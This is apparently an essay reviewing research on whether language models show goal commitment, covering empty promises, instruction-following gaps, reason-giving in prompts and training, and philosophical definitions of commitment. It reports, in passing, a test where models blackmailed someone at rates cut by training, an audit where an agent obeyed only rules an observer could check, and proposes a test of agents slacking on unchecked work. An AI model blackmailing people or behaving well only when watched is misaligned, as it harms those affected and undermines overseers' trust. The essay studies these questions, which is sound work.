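Telling the small models that they could not act between messages reduced their failures from 46 to 25 per cent. Many of the empty promises therefore came from missing information about their situation, and it would be odd to call them signs of weak commitment.

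Once the small models had a scheduling tool, they could make a real promise by calling it. They did not call it for about 8 per cent of the promises that needed it. These cases come closer to a lack of commitment, since the model could have used the tool to keep its word but didn't. Telling the models about their situation did not reduce such cases, presumably because that information did not include an instruction to use the tool.

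A model can also state its task correctly and then fail to do it. *ICLWorld* (2026) tests whether agents can learn a user's rule from a demonstration and apply it to computer or robot tasks. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified the rule in 97.3 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the computer tasks. Yet in 53 to 69 per cent of cases, agents identified the rule and did not carry it out.

This isn't evidence of low commitment either, because an agent can know its goal and still lack the ability to reach it. The gap between knowing and doing was especially wide with robots, where the physical work is hard. But it does show that an agent's answers about what its goal is, or whether it intends to reach it, are a poor guide to what it will do.

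### Reasons in instructions

Latham and Erez concluded that people commit more strongly to an assigned goal when somebody explains it. Anthropic's guide similarly recommends telling Claude why an instruction matters. For example, instead of writing only "NEVER use ellipses", it suggests explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce them. It also compares Claude to a new employee who doesn't yet know how the organisation works.

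The guide resembles advice to "tell and sell", but it explains differently why reasons help. An earlier version said that a reason can give Claude "more information about your goals". For example, a model told that a speech engine will read its reply can work out, without further instruction, that it should avoid tables and emoji. Li and Butler found that reasons raised people's commitment partly because people felt fairly treated, but Anthropic's advice doesn't depend on Claude feeling that way.

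*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to the whole of Claude's character. Anthropic published the document, which is written primarily for Claude, in January 2026 and uses it in training. The company's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles. In announcing the new one, Anthropic wrote that it needed to explain the behavior it wanted, "rather than merely specify" it, so that models could exercise good judgment in unfamiliar situations.

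The list of authors includes "several Claude models", which might suggest participation as well as explanation, though it does not show how much influence the models had.

The closest thing to a controlled test of how reasons affect a model concerns training. Anthropic describes an experiment in which two copies of a model first learned from documents explaining a preference for certain cheeses. One copy's documents attributed the preference to affordability, and the other's to support for American products. Both copies then trained on the same examples of cheese preferences. Afterwards, each extended its preferences to new cases in line with the reason it had learned.

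Because the examples were identical, the difference must have come from the documents. This is good evidence that reasons affect how a model generalises. But it also fits the informational account very well, since only the documents showed which value lay behind the examples. The experiment gives no reason to think that either copy held its preferences more firmly.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) reports that training on examples of good behavior was often not enough, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others was more effective. The website Clauday gives figures from a test in which a model has an opportunity to blackmail someone. Training on good responses reduced the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 per cent, and adding ethical deliberation to the same responses reduced it to 3 per cent. If these figures are right, the effect is large, but the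 responses with deliberation also contained more text to learn from.

Evidence about giving reasons in ordinary prompts is much weaker. *Think Before You Act* (2026) recommends that rules for agents include a rationale, because people follow rules more consistently when they understand them. It is reasonable to expect the same of models, but research on people can't establish it. A personal blog post, *anthropic almost zeroed out agentic misalignment in claude* (2026), describes an informal comparison in which models switched off coloured output more often when the prompt explained that colour codes waste tokens. The post gives only rough figures, with lapses falling from "a few percent" to one or two percent, and mentions no control prompt with filler text in place of the explanation.

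A researcher could test whether giving a model the reason for a rule does more than add information. In an invented example, a model is told only not to use ellipses, and over 1,000 replies it uses 40 ellipses and 200 other symbols that the speech engine can't pronounce. When it is also given the reason, it still uses 40 ellipses but only 50 of the other symbols. The reason has then helped by adding information that the rule left out. If the ellipses also fell from 40 to 10, the added information would not fully explain the improvement, because the rule had already forbidden ellipses.

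The extra improvement could still come from the instruction's length, or from its merely sounding like an explanation. People sometimes respond to the form of a reason. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues published experiments in which someone asked to go ahead of others in a queue for a photocopier. When the request was for only a few pages, 60 per cent of people agreed if no reason was given, and 93 per cent agreed if the request included "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. With a real reason, 94 per cent agreed. Models that learned from human writing might respond similarly.

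To separate these possibilities, a researcher could compare several versions of the same instruction:

| Version | What it adds to the bare rule |
|---|---|
| Rule with filler | Length |
| Rule with an empty reason, such as "because they must not appear" | Length and the form of a reason |
| Rule with a list of everything the engine can't pronounce | The practical information, but no reason |
| Rule with the real reason | A reason from which the model can work out the information |

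If the real reason still reduced ellipses more than any other version, length, form and practical information could not explain the difference. But the model might have inferred from the reason that the rule was important, so the researcher would have to state the importance equally strongly in every version. Any remaining advantage would be the best candidate for something like the commitment that explanations seem to produce in people. It would be most convincing on long tasks where the model had repeated chances to give up.

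### What commitment requires

Even perfect experiments would leave a disagreement about what "commitment" means. In 1990, the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined it functionally. Under their definition, a committed agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has reached the goal, that it can't reach it, or that the reason for having it no longer applies. The definition doesn't mention feelings, so a program could meet it.

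GPT-5.1 came close to meeting the definition of commitment in the trading experiments. It held to its goal under pressure, corrected a portfolio that another model had let drift, and changed course when its instructions changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not meet it in the fishing game, because it kept to one animal after that animal was no longer the best way to fill nets.

One objection to the functional view is that a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees even when somebody opens a window, yet nobody calls it committed. A defender can answer that a thermostat has only one response, while an agent can try several methods and weigh one goal against another. This answer works only if the agent's behavior is flexible, so it doesn't support calling a model committed when it merely repeats itself.

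The functional view also works best if the different signs of commitment correlate, as the answers to a good questionnaire do. Menon and colleagues found that models that followed the system prompt when a user contradicted it were not reliably the ones that resisted drift. For the models they tested, reporting each kind of persistence separately is safer than giving a model a single level of commitment.

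Others would say that commitment requires pursuing a goal despite a competing aim, as when an employee finishes a report although she would rather go home. On this view, a model with no competing aim cannot show commitment to its assigned goal. The messages about emissions in the trading game came from outside the models and may not have given them such an aim.

However, training can give a model something like a rival aim. *ICLWorld* gave agents different versions of the rule for each task, and the agents rarely succeeded under every version. This is probably in part because some versions went against what the agents would have done anyway. To measure commitment, researchers should therefore assign goals that conflict with a model's usual tendencies, since success at a goal that fits those tendencies may only reflect habit.

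A stronger requirement is that the goal must matter to whoever pursues it. Psychologists' questionnaires lend this some support, because they include questions about how much people care about a goal. Whether anything matters to a language model in this sense is an open question, and none of the experiments described here could answer it. But the requirement may be too strict if it means feeling at every moment that the goal matters. A surgeon six hours into an operation may feel little except tiredness, and she is still committed to finishing it.

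The last requirement is a self that could refuse. Latham's idea that a reasonable goal falls within a zone of indifference makes sense only for someone who would reject a goal outside it. Models do refuse some requests, but a drift score can count such a refusal as a lapse. Menon and colleagues also told agents running a simulated emergency room to put insured patients first, while messages urged them to treat the sickest. An agent that put the sickest patients first would receive a high drift score, although many people would approve of its disobedience.

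A model's refusal could still be its own even though developers trained it to refuse, because parents and teachers also shape what people refuse to do. The empty promises give a sceptic a better argument. A person who promises to call tomorrow keeps that intention overnight, but a chatbot without memory or a scheduler keeps no trace of its promise after the conversation ends, so nothing is left that could be committed to it.

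Finally, some would say that instructed models merely comply, like a worker who keeps at a task only while the supervisor is watching. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an audit of an agent that helped people reflect. The agent followed only rules that an observer could check by counting, such as a limit of two sentences per reply. It did not follow rules about its manner, such as not being too agreeable.

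The pattern has other possible explanations. "Use two sentences" is clearer than "don't be too agreeable", and training may have made agreeableness hard to override. Some of the countable rules also went unfollowed, so being able to check a rule did not guarantee obedience. If compliance means giving in against one's own will, a model without a will of its own can't comply either. It can only follow instructions, which is probably the safest description of what most current evidence shows.

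A fairer test would give an agent a task with two equally clear and difficult halves, such as verifying 200 addresses in each of two files, and tell it that somebody will check only the first file. Equal care with both files would be evidence against mere compliance. If the agent verified only the first file carefully, that would be evidence of mere compliance, unless it had taken the check as a sign that its user cared less about the second.
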